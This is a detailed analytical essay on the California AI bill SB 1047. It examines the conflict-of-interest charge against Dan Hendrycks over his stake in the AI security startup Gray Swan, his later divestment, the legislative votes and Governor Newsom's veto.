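The bill did not expressly prevent a company from selling testing tools to a developer and then auditing the same developer. Such a company would have been judging its own product, and if the tool had missed a dangerous ability, the company would have had a commercial reason to overlook it. For much the same reason, American rules on financial audits generally bar an accounting firm from keeping the books of a listed company it audits. The phrase "best practices for auditors" and the later rules would probably have led to a similar bar. If so, a company such as Gray Swan would have had to choose, for each developer, between selling it tools and auditing it.

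The bill also did not prevent someone who had campaigned for it from owning an auditing company. The conflict-of-interest rule for board members might have kept such a person off the board, since the board approved the rules that audits had to follow and so arguably regulated the company.

### How large the market might have been

Neither the bill nor the committee's analysis gives the price of an audit or the number of developers, so any estimate of the market depends on assumptions. An estimate is still useful because a conflict of interest matters more if the possible gain is large.

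The yearly market that the law would have created is roughly

N × (A + s × T)

where N is the number of developers with covered models, A is the price of a yearly audit, T is what a developer spends each year on outside testing tools and services, and s is the share of that spending that would not have happened without the law. The whole of A counts as new, on the assumption that few developers would have paid for a full compliance audit voluntarily.

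N, the number of developers covered by the bill, would have been small. In June 2024 the committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models used about a tenth of the computing power needed to count as covered. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were the obvious candidates for coverage by 2026, when audits were to begin, so five is a reasonable low estimate. The middle estimate of eight adds a few other large technology companies or foreign developers, and the high estimate of 15 allows for much faster growth. The $100 million cost threshold, which the agency could not change, would have kept the number down even as computing power became cheaper.

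The audit prices are guesses. A $1 million audit would equal 1 percent of the cost of training the cheapest covered model and 10 percent of the maximum penalty for a first harmful violation involving it.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (N) | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Yearly audit price (A) | $0.25 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| Yearly spending on testing tools (T) | $0.5 million | $2 million | $10 million |
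| Share of that spending due to the law (s) | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| New spending on audits | $1.25 million | $8 million | $75 million |
| New spending on testing tools | $0.25 million | $4 million | $75 million |
| **Total per year** | **$1.5 million** | **$12 million** | **$150 million** |

The high total is a hundred times the low one, so the estimate supports only rough conclusions. The price of an audit affects the total most. The middle case totals $12 million. Changing one assumption at a time to its high value raises that to $44 million with a $5 million audit, $28 million with higher spending on tools, $22.5 million with 15 developers, and $16 million with a larger share due to the law.

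No single company would have captured all of this spending. A startup that won a fifth of the new spending on testing tools and did no audits would have gained about $50,000 a year in the low case, $800,000 in the middle case and $15 million in the high case. If it had also won a fifth of the audit work, from developers that did not use its tools, the middle figure would have risen to $2.4 million and the high one to $30 million. These figures are revenues, not profits, and an owner would have received only part of the profits.

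The June version might have been worth more to auditors. A developer would have needed a certificate for each covered model before releasing it, rather than one audit a year. If eight developers each released two models a year, and each certificate or annual audit cost $1 million, auditors would have earned $16 million a year instead of $8 million. Accreditation would also have limited competition, which tends to raise prices. But auditors could not have earned anything from the requirement before 2028, which is a long time for a new company to wait.

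The estimate leaves out indirect demand, which could have been larger. Other states might have copied the law. Developers below the threshold might have bought tests to reassure their customers, and investors might have paid more for shares in a testing company because California required safety testing by law. A startup's value depends heavily on expectations of future demand, so an early shareholder could have gained much more than the first years' sales would suggest. That gain would also have been much harder to predict in June 2024, when the committee wrote the audit requirement.

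## The Gray Swan charge of July 2024

Hendrycks testified for SB 1047 on 2 July 2024, and Gray Swan announced itself publicly on 16 July. Within a day, critics on X were suspicious of a link between the two events, and on 19 July Pirate Wires published a detailed conflict-of-interest charge.

### The testimony of 2 July

The Assembly Judiciary Committee heard the bill that morning. The transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), shows Wiener introducing Hendrycks as the director of the Center for AI Safety, "one of our sponsors". Hendrycks clarified that the sponsor was a sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, but did not mention that he was its president.

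Each side had two main witnesses, who had about two minutes each. Hendrycks spent much of his time on his credentials. He had devised GELU, a mathematical function used in ChatGPT and other models, and had written some of the most widely used tests of what models can do. He and the company Scale AI had made a test related to weapons of mass destruction. He then said that "clear requirements around safety testing, security, and transparency" would give companies powerful incentives to put safety first.

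When a committee member asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, Hendrycks said companies had already promised this kind of testing at the White House and at a summit in Seoul. But he did not think anyone should rely on those promises, because Meta and Microsoft had disbanded their responsible-AI teams and safety staff had been leaving OpenAI.

Hendrycks did not mention Gray Swan either time. Nobody who spoke on the bill mentioned outside audits, although another Assembly committee had made them mandatory two weeks earlier. Hendrycks did recommend safety testing to the legislators, and such testing was closer to Gray Swan's business than the audits were.

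Unlike Hendrycks, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified against the bill, told the committee about his own companies. He named four that he had co-founded and said that three of them were commercialising AI. He probably meant this as a credential rather than a disclosure, but it let the committee take his interests into account. The chair, Ash Kalra, set out the rules for witnesses at the start of the hearing and did not ask anyone about financial interests. Hendrycks therefore broke none of the rules Kalra announced, but the members heard him as the head of a nonprofit and had no easy way to find out about Gray Swan.

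The sponsors already knew that opponents were questioning their motives. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said at the same hearing that people had attacked his group's credibility and threatened its members. Until the launch, critics of Hendrycks had focused on his other connections. On 15 July, Fortune (2024) described him in an article on the bill as an adviser to xAI whose nonprofit had received money from Open Philanthropy.

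### Gray Swan at its launch

Gray Swan operated in "stealth mode", without publicity, until 16 July. Its founders included two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. A 2026 version of the company's website, *Research-First AI Security*, lists them as Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive, and Zico Kolter, the chief scientist. In 2023 they and several colleagues showed that a computer could automatically find strings of text that make chatbots ignore their safety training.

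The 2026 page does not list Hendrycks. According to Pirate Wires, the website listed him in July 2024 as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

Gray Swan launched with two products. Shade automatically attacked a customer's model to find requests that would get past its safeguards, and Cygnet was a language model built to resist such attacks. The difference matters for the charge because a company training its own large model would have had an obvious use for Shade but little reason to buy someone else's model. It might have paid for the methods behind Cygnet, but Cygnet's more natural customers were businesses that wanted a safer chatbot.

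Gray Swan also had a contract with the UK government, worth about £129,000 (roughly $167,000), for work on safeguards and "offensive cyber capability measurement", or measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Since the company had two finished products and a government contract on 16 July, it was almost certainly operating when Hendrycks testified two weeks earlier.

### Hendrycks's first replies

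Hendrycks answered his critics on X on 17 July, two days before the article appeared. He wrote that the audits in SB 1047 were the kind the accounting firm PwC carries out, in which auditors ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did" and not whether the testing was good enough. In another reply he said that offering such audits was "not the intention or the plan" for Gray Swan. He added that, as an adviser, he was not involved in any effort to offer audits relevant to the bill, at Gray Swan or elsewhere.

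He described the audits accurately, and Gray Swan had no obvious advantage in work of that kind.

But the reply dealt only with audits and left open whether Gray Swan would sell testing tools to developers that the bill required to test their models. It also covered only his work at the company, and a shareholder can profit from sales he plays no part in. "Advisor" was accurate, but "co-founder" was the more relevant part of his title, because founders normally own a substantial share of a company and advisors often own little or nothing.

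### The article of 19 July

Brandon Gorrell's *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (2024) appeared in Pirate Wires that Friday. The web version is dated 19 July. A newsletter copy is dated 19 June, which must be a mistake, because the article discusses both the July testimony and the launch. The headline asserts a conflict of interest, but the text says only that there could be one.

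Gorrell's argument has five premises:

1. The CAIS Action Fund wrote the bill in all but name, and Hendrycks appears to have been deeply involved.
2. The bill would create a market for compliance, because it required safety protocols and outside audits.
3. Gray Swan could serve that market. A firm like PwC might do the audit, but it would need data that a tool like Shade had collected.
4. As a co-founder, Hendrycks could profit.
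5. If the company's tools became the accepted way to judge safety, he and the company would also gain great power over the AI industry.

Gorrell added that customers and regulators might favour a company whose co-founder had helped draft the law. He also thought the British contract left Gray Swan well placed to promote a similar law in the UK, but he offered no evidence that anyone had planned this.

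He called Hendrycks's replies "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". Besides the point about data, he objected that Hendrycks had left "co-founder" out of his title, and that denying a plan to offer audits is weaker than denying that the company would ever offer them. The last objection asks for a lot. Nobody can truthfully guarantee what a new company will sell in three years, though Gray Swan could have promised not to audit under the bill. (The company issued its own statement on 25 July.)

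Pirate Wires later made two corrections. In an editor's note, it withdrew the article's claim that the bill would let the Frontier Model Division designate outside auditors. The mistake is understandable, because the committee's June amendments did give the Division power to accredit auditors. The correction suggests that this power was already gone from the 3 July text, though the later bill versions alone can't establish that it was removed that early.

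The other correction concerned the order of events that led to the Action Fund's creation, in which the senator made the first contact. This weakens any suggestion that Hendrycks set out to create a market for his company, but it does not affect what he might have gained once he was involved.

### Hendrycks's part in the bill

Gorrell's evidence about Hendrycks personally was his testimony and a long thread he posted soon after the bill's introduction, explaining and defending it. The thread linked to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that asked visitors to contact their legislators. This shows that Hendrycks advocated for the bill but doesn't establish that he helped write it.

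There is better evidence than the article had. It would be surprising if an AI researcher running both CAIS and the Action Fund had no say in the technical detail the sponsors supplied. Later writers made stronger claims. Ball called him "the intellectual driving force behind SB 1047", and Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, wrote that he had played "a big role in drafting" it. Neither names a clause he wrote or asked for.

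Hendrycks had enough influence for his private interests to matter, but the claim that he "wrote the bill" is unproven. The evidence for it is weakest on the outside audits, the provision Gorrell emphasised most, because an Assembly committee made them compulsory.

### The demand the bill would have created

Gorrell was right that an auditor would need test data to check whether a developer had followed its own testing procedure. But developers would not have needed a tool like Shade, since they could have used their own staff and software.

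How much new testing the bill would have caused depends on what the companies would have done without it. At the hearing, Wiener repeatedly said that all the large laboratories had committed to safety evaluations, which implies that the law would have added little. Hendrycks agreed that they had made these commitments but said they might not keep them. If he was right, the bill would have led to additional testing, and some of that work would have gone to companies like Gray Swan. Both his argument for the bill and the critics' case against him therefore depended on the prediction that companies would test less without the law.

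The number of customers is also uncertain. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, argued in a letter to Wiener that the bill's thresholds would soon cover many startups, because the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold each year. The firm also complained that the lack of standard benchmarks for AI safety would make the audits difficult for both auditors and companies. If the firm was right on both points, more developers would have needed outside help, and Gray Swan's potential market would have been larger than the sponsors' account of the bill implied.

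Some new demand for testing was likely, then, but its size was a guess in July 2024 and still is.

### Whether Gray Swan could have met it

The founders specialized in breaking the safeguards of language models, and Shade automated that work. The British contract is the best evidence here because a government was already paying Gray Swan to measure an ability closely related to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 1047 required developers to test for damage from such attacks, among other harms.

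The company could have competed for this work, but whether it would have won much of it is conjecture. Its rivals would have included the developers' own teams and other outside testers. Scale AI had worked with Hendrycks on the weapons test he described to the committee. Chris Painter, policy director of the evaluation group METR, was at the same hearing to answer technical questions about safety testing.

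As a rough estimate, if eight developers had each bought one job the size of the British government's contract every year, Gray Swan would have taken in about $1.3 million annually. That would have helped a startup but not made its owners rich. Larger developers might have paid much more than the British government did.

Gorrell called Gray Swan an "AI safety compliance company", a description that assumes a link to SB 1047. On its 2026 page, Gray Swan describes its business as security and says it sells automated attacks, continuous red teaming and protection for models in use. Companies have reasons to buy these whether or not a law requires them to. For example, a chatbot that gives away private data is a commercial problem even where no law applies. The British contract did not depend on SB 1047 either, so Gray Swan had a business without the bill.

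### What Hendrycks might have gained

No one disputes that Hendrycks, a co-founder of Gray Swan, had a financial stake in the company. He soon announced that he would give up his equity. Neither Gorrell nor Ball said how large the stake was or what the company was worth, and without those figures nobody can say how much SB 1047 might have been worth to him.

Astral Codex Ten's account of the campaign said that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity after "trolls" used it against him. After some readers objected, Scott Alexander added a footnote explaining that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The $20 million was xAI equity that Hendrycks says he turned down.

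Suppose, for illustration, that Hendrycks owned a tenth of Gray Swan and investors valued the company at ten times its yearly revenue. Each extra dollar of yearly revenue would then add ten dollars to the company's value and one dollar to his stake. If the bill brought Gray Swan $800,000 a year in new sales of testing tools, a middling guess, his stake would rise by $800,000. If it brought in $50,000 or $15 million a year instead, his stake would rise by that amount. The ownership share and the valuation multiple are both assumptions, and a startup's value can change for many other reasons.

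Most people would consider $800,000 enough to affect someone's judgement. Hendrycks said, however, that he had refused a far larger sum in xAI shares, which someone trying to get rich from AI would more likely have accepted. This makes it less plausible that he supported the bill for profit. He still had a conflict of interest, because people ask about financial interests to avoid having to judge motives.

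### Power over AI standards

Gorrell's claim that Hendrycks could gain "outsized power over the AI sector" is the weakest part of the article. The claim would be true only if Gray Swan both set the safety standard and controlled its enforcement. The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General, and an auditor could report violations but could not punish them.

The claim's best support had been the withdrawn statement about the Division designating auditors. If the state had chosen a few auditors and Gray Swan had been one of them, the company might have had a say over which models reached the public. Pirate Wires corrected the statement but did not change the conclusion.

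A milder version of the charge is more believable. A testing tool that every developer uses does become a sort of standard, and its makers influence what counts as safe. But Hendrycks already had this kind of influence through his benchmarks, which companies had adopted even though no law required it and they bought nothing from him.

### A conflict without a tailored clause

No critic has identified a clause favouring Gray Swan that the sponsors requested, so there is no direct evidence that someone wrote the bill for profit. In June the bill lost its clause on outside testing organisations, which is evidence against the charge.

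A conflict of interest does not depend on such a clause. Hendrycks had a potential conflict on 2 July, when he was advising legislators to require safety testing while he owned part of a company that sold it. From 16 July, when his title was public on the website, there was also the appearance of a conflict. A legislator who had known about the stake might still have agreed with all of his testimony, but could have asked, for instance, whether developers would have to buy tests from outside.

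The timing made the appearance worse. The company launched two weeks after the testimony, so it looked as though he had kept it quiet until the hearing was over. Startups often hide their products until they are ready, and that may be the only reason he did. He might have been reluctant to announce the company early at a public hearing, but he could have told Wiener and the committee privately. It is unclear whether Wiener knew about Gray Swan before it launched.

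One sentence of disclosure would have made the article much weaker, because Gorrell's most effective material was the contrast between Hendrycks's public advocacy and a company few people had heard of.

### How the charge spread

Most of the documented repetitions of the charge come from writers. Garry Tan's jibe about effective altruists, sometimes mentioned alongside it, appeared before Gray Swan launched and was about the bill's other backers. Andreessen Horowitz had a strong interest in discrediting the bill, but its fourteen-page letter of 2 August did not mention Hendrycks or the company. The letter did object that the required outside audits would be costly and difficult. The firm's lawyers may have thought a personal accusation out of place in a letter to a senator.

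Ball took up the charge in Pirate Wires in August, in more careful language than Gorrell's. He wrote that Hendrycks had co-founded the startup while drafting SB 1047, and that it "may well end up providing SB 1047 compliance services". He treated the case as an example of how easily conflicts arise when one person works on research, policy and startups at once. That description is fair, and it doesn't imply that anyone acted in bad faith. Ball also suggested that people who draft laws are often well placed for jobs enforcing them, but he named no post that Hendrycks wanted or might have received.

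By November the story had reached the business press in a shorter and less accurate form. In a Fortune article about Hendrycks's new post as an adviser to Scale AI, Goldman recalled that critics, whom she did not name, had attacked him as "an investor" in Gray Swan. She wrote that they had alleged a conflict because the bill would make companies use auditing tools, which the bill did not require.

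## Hendrycks gives up his stake, July 2024

On 25 July 2024, six days after the Pirate Wires article, Gray Swan (2024) announced in a statement about SB 1047 and the company's founding team that Hendrycks had decided to "divest his entire financial stake". He would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. Goldman later reported that Hendrycks had also announced this on X.

### What Gray Swan promised

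Gray Swan said it was responding because Hendrycks "has been associated with" the bill. It said he was giving up his stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict". The company acknowledged that people might see a conflict but did not concede that he had one.

Gray Swan took no position on SB 1047 and let its employees express their own views. It said it would not design products to satisfy the bill's audit requirements, and that it was not and would not become "an AI compliance auditing company". This went further than Hendrycks's 17 July reply, which had denied only a plan to offer such audits.

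Gray Swan made no similar promise about testing. A developer that had to test its model under the bill could still have bought Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool. The company said it wanted its products to be useful to AI developers of every size, which included the few that the bill covered. It also said its business model was "independent from the provisions of the bill". That is believable, since it already had a government contract, but the bill could still have increased its sales.

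The divestment therefore mattered more than the promise. Once Hendrycks owned nothing, he had no direct financial interest in how many developers bought Shade.

### What is known of the transaction

Nobody seems to have published the size of the stake, who received it or when the transfer took place.

Descriptions of Hendrycks's holding imply very different sizes. Gray Swan had called him a co-founder on its website, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who defended him, said he held adviser shares. A founder often owns 10 percent or more of a young company, and an adviser usually gets less than 1 percent. At a hypothetical valuation of $20 million, a 10 percent stake would have been worth $2 million and a 0.5 percent stake $100,000. The website is the better evidence because it was the company's own description, but Hendrycks was also running a charity and may have taken a smaller share than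 the other founders.

Mowshowitz wrote at the time that Hendrycks had given up the shares for no compensation, but he did not explain how he knew. Gray Swan used the word "unpaid" to describe Hendrycks's advisory work, not the shares. Still, Alexander also wrote of Hendrycks giving equity away.

How well the divestment resolved the alleged conflict of interest depends on who received the shares. If Gray Swan had cancelled them, the remaining owners would each have held a slightly larger part of the company. If Hendrycks had donated them to CAIS, the charity would have owned part of a company that might benefit from the bill its affiliate sponsored. There is no sign that he did this, but "divest" could describe such a donation.

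The announcement of 25 July described only a decision to give up the stake. The best evidence that Hendrycks went through with it comes from November, when he became an adviser to Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models. He told Goldman that Scale would pay him $12 a year, compared with $1 from xAI, and that "as with other advisory roles, I don't have any equity". If he was still advising Gray Swan, as he had said he would, then he no longer held shares in it by 13 November. The transfer probably happened much earlier, since Mowshowitz had written of it in the past tense around the start of August.

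### The $20 million figure

Scott Alexander confused two separate decisions when he gave a figure of $20 million, which he later corrected. That was the value of the xAI equity Hendrycks says he turned down, not of the Gray Swan shares he gave up.

Hendrycks gave up the Gray Swan shares after critics brought them up. But his arrangement with xAI, which TIME reported in 2023, came before SB 1047, so criticism over the bill could not have prompted it. Hendrycks is the only source for the value of the xAI shares, and it is unclear when he or anyone else estimated it. Because xAI was growing fast, the shares might have been worth much less when he refused them than a year later.

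The xAI decision is better evidence of Hendrycks's motives than the divestment because nobody had yet accused him of trying to profit from the bill. But it also makes the Gray Swan stake he held in July 2024 harder to explain, since he knew by 2023 that shares in an AI company could compromise someone in his position.

Hendrycks may have thought xAI and Gray Swan were different cases. xAI was building models that SB 1047 would regulate, while Gray Swan sold ways of attacking and protecting models, which was close to his own research. He may have seen a stake in Gray Swan as a way to support safety work. For a legislator, though, the danger of a conflict of interest was much the same in both cases, because a law can enrich companies that help others comply as well as the companies it regulates.

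### What the divestment fixed

Once Hendrycks gave up his shares, he could no longer profit directly from any demand that SB 1047 created. The last important changes to the bill came in August. If he advised on those changes or tried to persuade the governor to sign the bill, he did so after announcing that he would give up his stake, and probably after he had given it up.

Hendrycks had already advocated for the bill when he divested. Semafor had named him in early June as one of its chief backers, and he had testified in July. Until Gray Swan launched, people who listened to him had no public way to learn about his stake. It is not known when he acquired it, so some of his early advocacy may predate it. But the company had probably existed for months before its launch.

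Any wording based on Hendrycks's advice also stayed in the bill unless someone removed it. CAIS could have asked an outside specialist to review the sponsors' suggestions, particularly those on testing, and published the result, but there is no record that it did.

Hendrycks also kept a connection to Gray Swan, which said it looked forward to his "continued contributions to our products and services". He would still be helping the company succeed, alongside founders who presumably still owned their shares. Loyalty to colleagues and pride in a product can affect judgement, as money can. Conflict-of-interest rules focus on money partly because it is easier to measure. Even California's rule for public officials, which did not apply to Hendrycks, would probably not have covered an unpaid adviser without shares.

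Gray Swan's statement dealt only with Hendrycks and did not say whether anyone else worked for both the company and CAIS, or whether other CAIS staff owned shares in Gray Swan. Gorrell did not identify anyone else with ties to both organizations. If a colleague had also advised on SB 1047 and owned part of Gray Swan, Hendrycks's divestment would not have addressed that person's stake.

Neither Gray Swan's statement nor Goldman's account of Hendrycks's post includes a promise not to take equity again. A promise to stay out for, say, five years would have addressed the suspicion that he could become an owner again once the law was in force. His November remark shows only that he had not taken equity again in the first few months.

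### Disclosure or recusal instead

If Hendrycks already owned the shares in April, when the Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill, he could have told Wiener and the committee about them then. Legislators could then have allowed for his interest while they were still taking the sponsors' advice, and the Assembly committee that made audits compulsory in June could have known about it too. He divested in late July, after both committees had acted on the bill.

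If Hendrycks had disclosed his stake but kept it, legislators would have had to guess how much to discount his views, without knowing what the stake was worth unless he told them that too. Opponents would also have learned of the stake three months earlier, though the news would have been less damaging coming from him. If Gray Swan could not accept even a confidential disclosure before its launch, Hendrycks could have given up the shares before he began campaigning.

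Recusal would have been hard to make convincing. Others at the CAIS Action Fund, such as Nathan Calvin, could speak for the bill, but Hendrycks was its president, so he would have had to hand over supervision of the work on SB 1047 as well as stay away from hearings. Withdrawing only from the testing provisions would not have made sense, because testing was central to the bill. The campaign would have lost a prominent technical witness, and Hendrycks would still have owned shares that might rise in value if his colleagues succeeded.

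Divestment was therefore the best single remedy for the rest of the campaign, but only disclosure could have helped legislators judge the advice they had already heard. If Hendrycks had done both in the spring, he would have given up the same shares and left critics much less to discover.

### Proof of sincerity or an admission

Mowshowitz and Alexander both supported the bill. Mowshowitz took the divestment as proof of Hendrycks's sincerity. He called the attack on Hendrycks baseless and said Hendrycks could have been rich if he had worked on making AI more capable. Alexander likewise said Hendrycks was known as incorruptible because he had given up the equity, though Alexander's correction made that example much less dramatic.

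There is a good argument for their view. Gray Swan had a business without SB 1047, so Hendrycks could have kept his shares and stopped campaigning. Instead he gave up the shares and kept campaigning. Someone using the bill to make money would probably have done the opposite. How much this proves depends on the size of the stake, which is unknown. A small holding is fairly easy to give up when keeping it would endanger a campaign that has already taken months of work.

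It is harder to find a prominent person who called the divestment an admission. The bluntest statement of that view came from an anonymous reader of Alexander's account, who wrote that Hendrycks had divested only after getting caught. Dean Ball was still presenting the case as a conflict of interest in August, so the divestment evidently had not settled the matter for him, but he did not call it an admission. Pirate Wires added two editor's notes to Gorrell's article, but neither mentions the divestment, so readers now could easily think that Hendrycks still owns the shares.

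The anonymous reader was right about the order of events. Nothing public suggests that Hendrycks already planned to give up the stake when critics noticed it, and Goldman also described his announcement as a response to them. But the timing is weak evidence of wrongdoing. People entering public office often sell shares to prevent a conflict, and if selling were treated as an admission of wrongdoing, anyone with an awkward investment would have a reason to keep it.

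Hendrycks and Gray Swan did concede that the concern was reasonable enough to act on. Mowshowitz's "baselessly" is therefore too strong.

His defenders also asked why only one side had to give anything up. Mowshowitz contrasted Hendrycks with venture capitalists who opposed the bill, joking that they had no conflict of interest because they had no interest except profit. In The Nation, Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in OpenAI and that its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board. The firm had also recently backed a billion-dollar startup belonging to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Li had argued against SB 1047 in Fortune, and Lovely noted that the magazine's readers did not learn of the investment there. (Lovely is not a neutral observer either. Alexander describes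 him as an effective altruist.)

The comparison with the investors is weak because nobody mistakes a venture capital firm for a disinterested adviser. Li is a closer match because she, like Hendrycks, spoke as a technical expert, and her audience could not easily see her financial connection to one side of the argument.

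## What the allegations cost with legislators and the governor, August and September 2024

Hendrycks had announced in July that he would give up his stake in Gray Swan, but critics were still repeating the conflict-of-interest charge as the bill came up for its final votes. The charge could have led legislators to vote no or stay away, Wiener to weaken the clauses on testing and audits, or supporters to withdraw. Reporters could have made the sponsors' finances a regular part of the story, and Newsom could have held them against the bill when he vetoed it.

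### The votes before and after July

The votes in the first three rows below took place before Gray Swan launched. The last two took place after the Pirate Wires article.

| Date (2024) | Body | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 28 August | Assembly | 48 | 16 | 15 |
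| 29 August | Senate, final vote | 30 | 9 | 1 |

The early figures come from LegiScan's *Votes*. The Assembly result comes from the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). The Senate's final vote comes from BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, which copies the Legislature's history of the bill.

Some sources give different totals. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the Assembly vote as 49–15. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, reported it as 41–9, probably an early count from when the bill reached the 41 votes it needed. LegiScan's *Comments* page gives the Senate vote as 29–9. Members can sometimes add or change a vote after the roll call, so early counts can go out of date. The Journal records several such vote changes on other bills that day but none on SB 1047, so Wiener's office may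 have made a mistake.

Only the Senate's two votes compare the same chamber before and after the allegations. The Senate vote was 32–1 in May and 30–9 in August, so support fell by two votes and opposition rose by eight. Seven senators did not vote in May and only one did not vote in August, so most of the new noes could have come from senators who had not voted in May. The 48–16 vote in August took place in the Assembly, so it is not directly comparable with the Senate's May vote.

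Nine votes against a bill was also ordinary in the Senate. CalMatters' *Senate Floor*, a transcript of a session at the end of August, shows Wiener's bill on street design for state roads passing 31–9, and bills on housing and unemployment benefits drawing nine noes each. The Senate had nine Republicans at the time. The totals for SB 1047 don't show who voted which way, but they look more like a normal partisan split than a backlash against the bill's sponsors.

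In the Assembly, nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted no. Two other Republicans voted yes. The Republican opposition needs no special explanation, since 17 Republicans voted against an elections bill the same day. The seven Democrats are more notable because they opposed a bill from their own party. One of them, Evan Low, represented part of Silicon Valley and so had a local reason to listen to the technology industry. Nobody seems to have reported that any of the seven objected to the sponsors' finances.

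Between May and the end of August, OpenAI, former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco mayor London Breed publicly opposed the bill. Wiener rewrote parts of it, and Anthropic and Musk supported it. Any of these events could have moved votes, so the effect of the Gray Swan charge can't be isolated from vote totals alone.

Ash Kalra had chaired the hearing at which Hendrycks testified without mentioning his stake, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had chaired the committee that made audits compulsory. If any Assembly members had reason to feel misled, these two did, but the Assembly recorded both as voting yes on 28 August.

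The allegations may have lost the bill a few votes, but they did not come close to stopping it in the Legislature. It would have failed in the Assembly only if at least eight of the 48 members who voted yes had withheld their votes.

### Amendments and endorsements

Wiener weakened the bill in August, but the changes don't look like a response to the allegations. In *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, an article by the public broadcaster KQED, he said he had made them largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom, because California had a massive budget deficit. The deficit is a believable reason for dropping the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have cost money.

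The final version of the bill kept the compulsory audits, which Pirate Wires had attacked. If Wiener had wanted to answer the Gray Swan charge by amending the bill, he would more likely have removed them.

Senator Scott Wiener also did not distance himself from Hendrycks. His office's press release after the Assembly vote quoted both Hendrycks and Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund. If Wiener had come to see Hendrycks as an embarrassment, his office could have quoted only Calvin, or relied on the release's statement from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers in the world.

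No supporter is known to have withdrawn over Gray Swan, and several important ones joined after the charge, including Musk, Anthropic and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which was worried about AI copying its members' voices. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, published an article in Fortune supporting the bill on the day of the Assembly vote.

These endorsements show that the charge did not drive everyone away. The bill might have had more without it, but it is impossible to tell how many, because there would be no record of someone who read Pirate Wires and decided not to sign a letter.

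### What opponents and reporters raised

The bill's most prominent opponents mostly argued about its substance. Pelosi wrote that many in Congress thought SB 1047 was "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to KQED, which suggests they did not suspect its backers of trying to profit from it. In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz complained about the cost of audits but did not mention Hendrycks or Gray Swan.

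Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed the bill, came closer to raising the allegations when he asked KQED whether people wanted startups "hiring auditors and hiring consultants" to guard against hypothetical risks. But in the remarks KQED published, he talked only about the burden on startups and did not mention that one of the sponsors' leaders had owned part of a testing company.

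Neither KQED's article nor Ghaffary's Bloomberg report on the Assembly vote, which Fortune republished, mentions Gray Swan or the sponsors' donors. Ghaffary left out the company even though she wrote that the bill called for developers to submit their models to "third-party testing". That phrase confused audits with testing and made the bill sound more useful to a company like Gray Swan than it was.

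It is harder to tell what legislators said to one another, because the Assembly Journal records votes but not speeches. Neither Ghaffary nor Wiener's office described anyone raising the charge during the Assembly debate, but a short news story could easily leave out such a remark, and Wiener's office had no reason to repeat it. Private conversations with lobbyists are even harder to establish.

The hostile coverage was limited. Pirate Wires ran two long articles on the sponsors' interests, and people in the technology industry were more likely to read them than the general public was. Many of Newsom's friends and donors worked in that industry, so the articles could still have mattered despite their small readership.

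### Newsom's reason for the veto

The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. In the part of his veto message that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill "could give the public a false sense of security". He also worried about holding back innovation.

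This objection is unrelated to who sponsored the bill or who might sell services because of it. A conflict of interest would have been a reason, for example, to tighten the rules for auditors or to distrust the sponsors' technical advice, but not to prefer a law that also covered small models.

Scott Alexander thought Newsom's reason was insincere. Opponents had mostly worried that the bill would burden smaller developers, and supporters had promised that it would not, so he doubted that anyone wanted it to cover small models too. One of his sources suggested, more charitably, that Newsom wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models.

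Some people did want the law to regulate uses of AI. Ng told KQED that it should address "concrete risks of actual applications", and Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI startup, told Goldman in July that practical legislation would deal with uses such as autonomous weapons and voice-cloning scams. Alexander replied that regulating uses would do little about the dangers SB 1047 was meant to address, because a terrorist who adapts a model to build a weapon will not obey California's rules. That is a good objection to Newsom's policy, but it doesn't prove that he was hiding his motive.

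The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with 30 votes and the Assembly with 48, six short of two-thirds. Even if the conflict-of-interest allegations lost the bill those six votes, they probably made no difference, because the Legislature had not overridden a governor's veto in more than 40 years.

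### Lobbying by investors close to Newsom

Alexander himself attributed the veto to pressure from wealthy technology investors, naming Ron Conway first. Conway, a San Francisco venture investor, had helped organise technology companies against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and had given $200,000 to the campaign against it. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Conway "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047. He thought something similar was probably true of Garry Tan and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and referred readers to Politico for more.

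The donation shows that Conway had helped Newsom when Newsom needed it, which would normally get a donor's calls returned, but not that Newsom vetoed the bill as a favour. Alexander, who supported the bill, did not say what Conway told the governor or how the governor answered. He also admitted that he did not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill.

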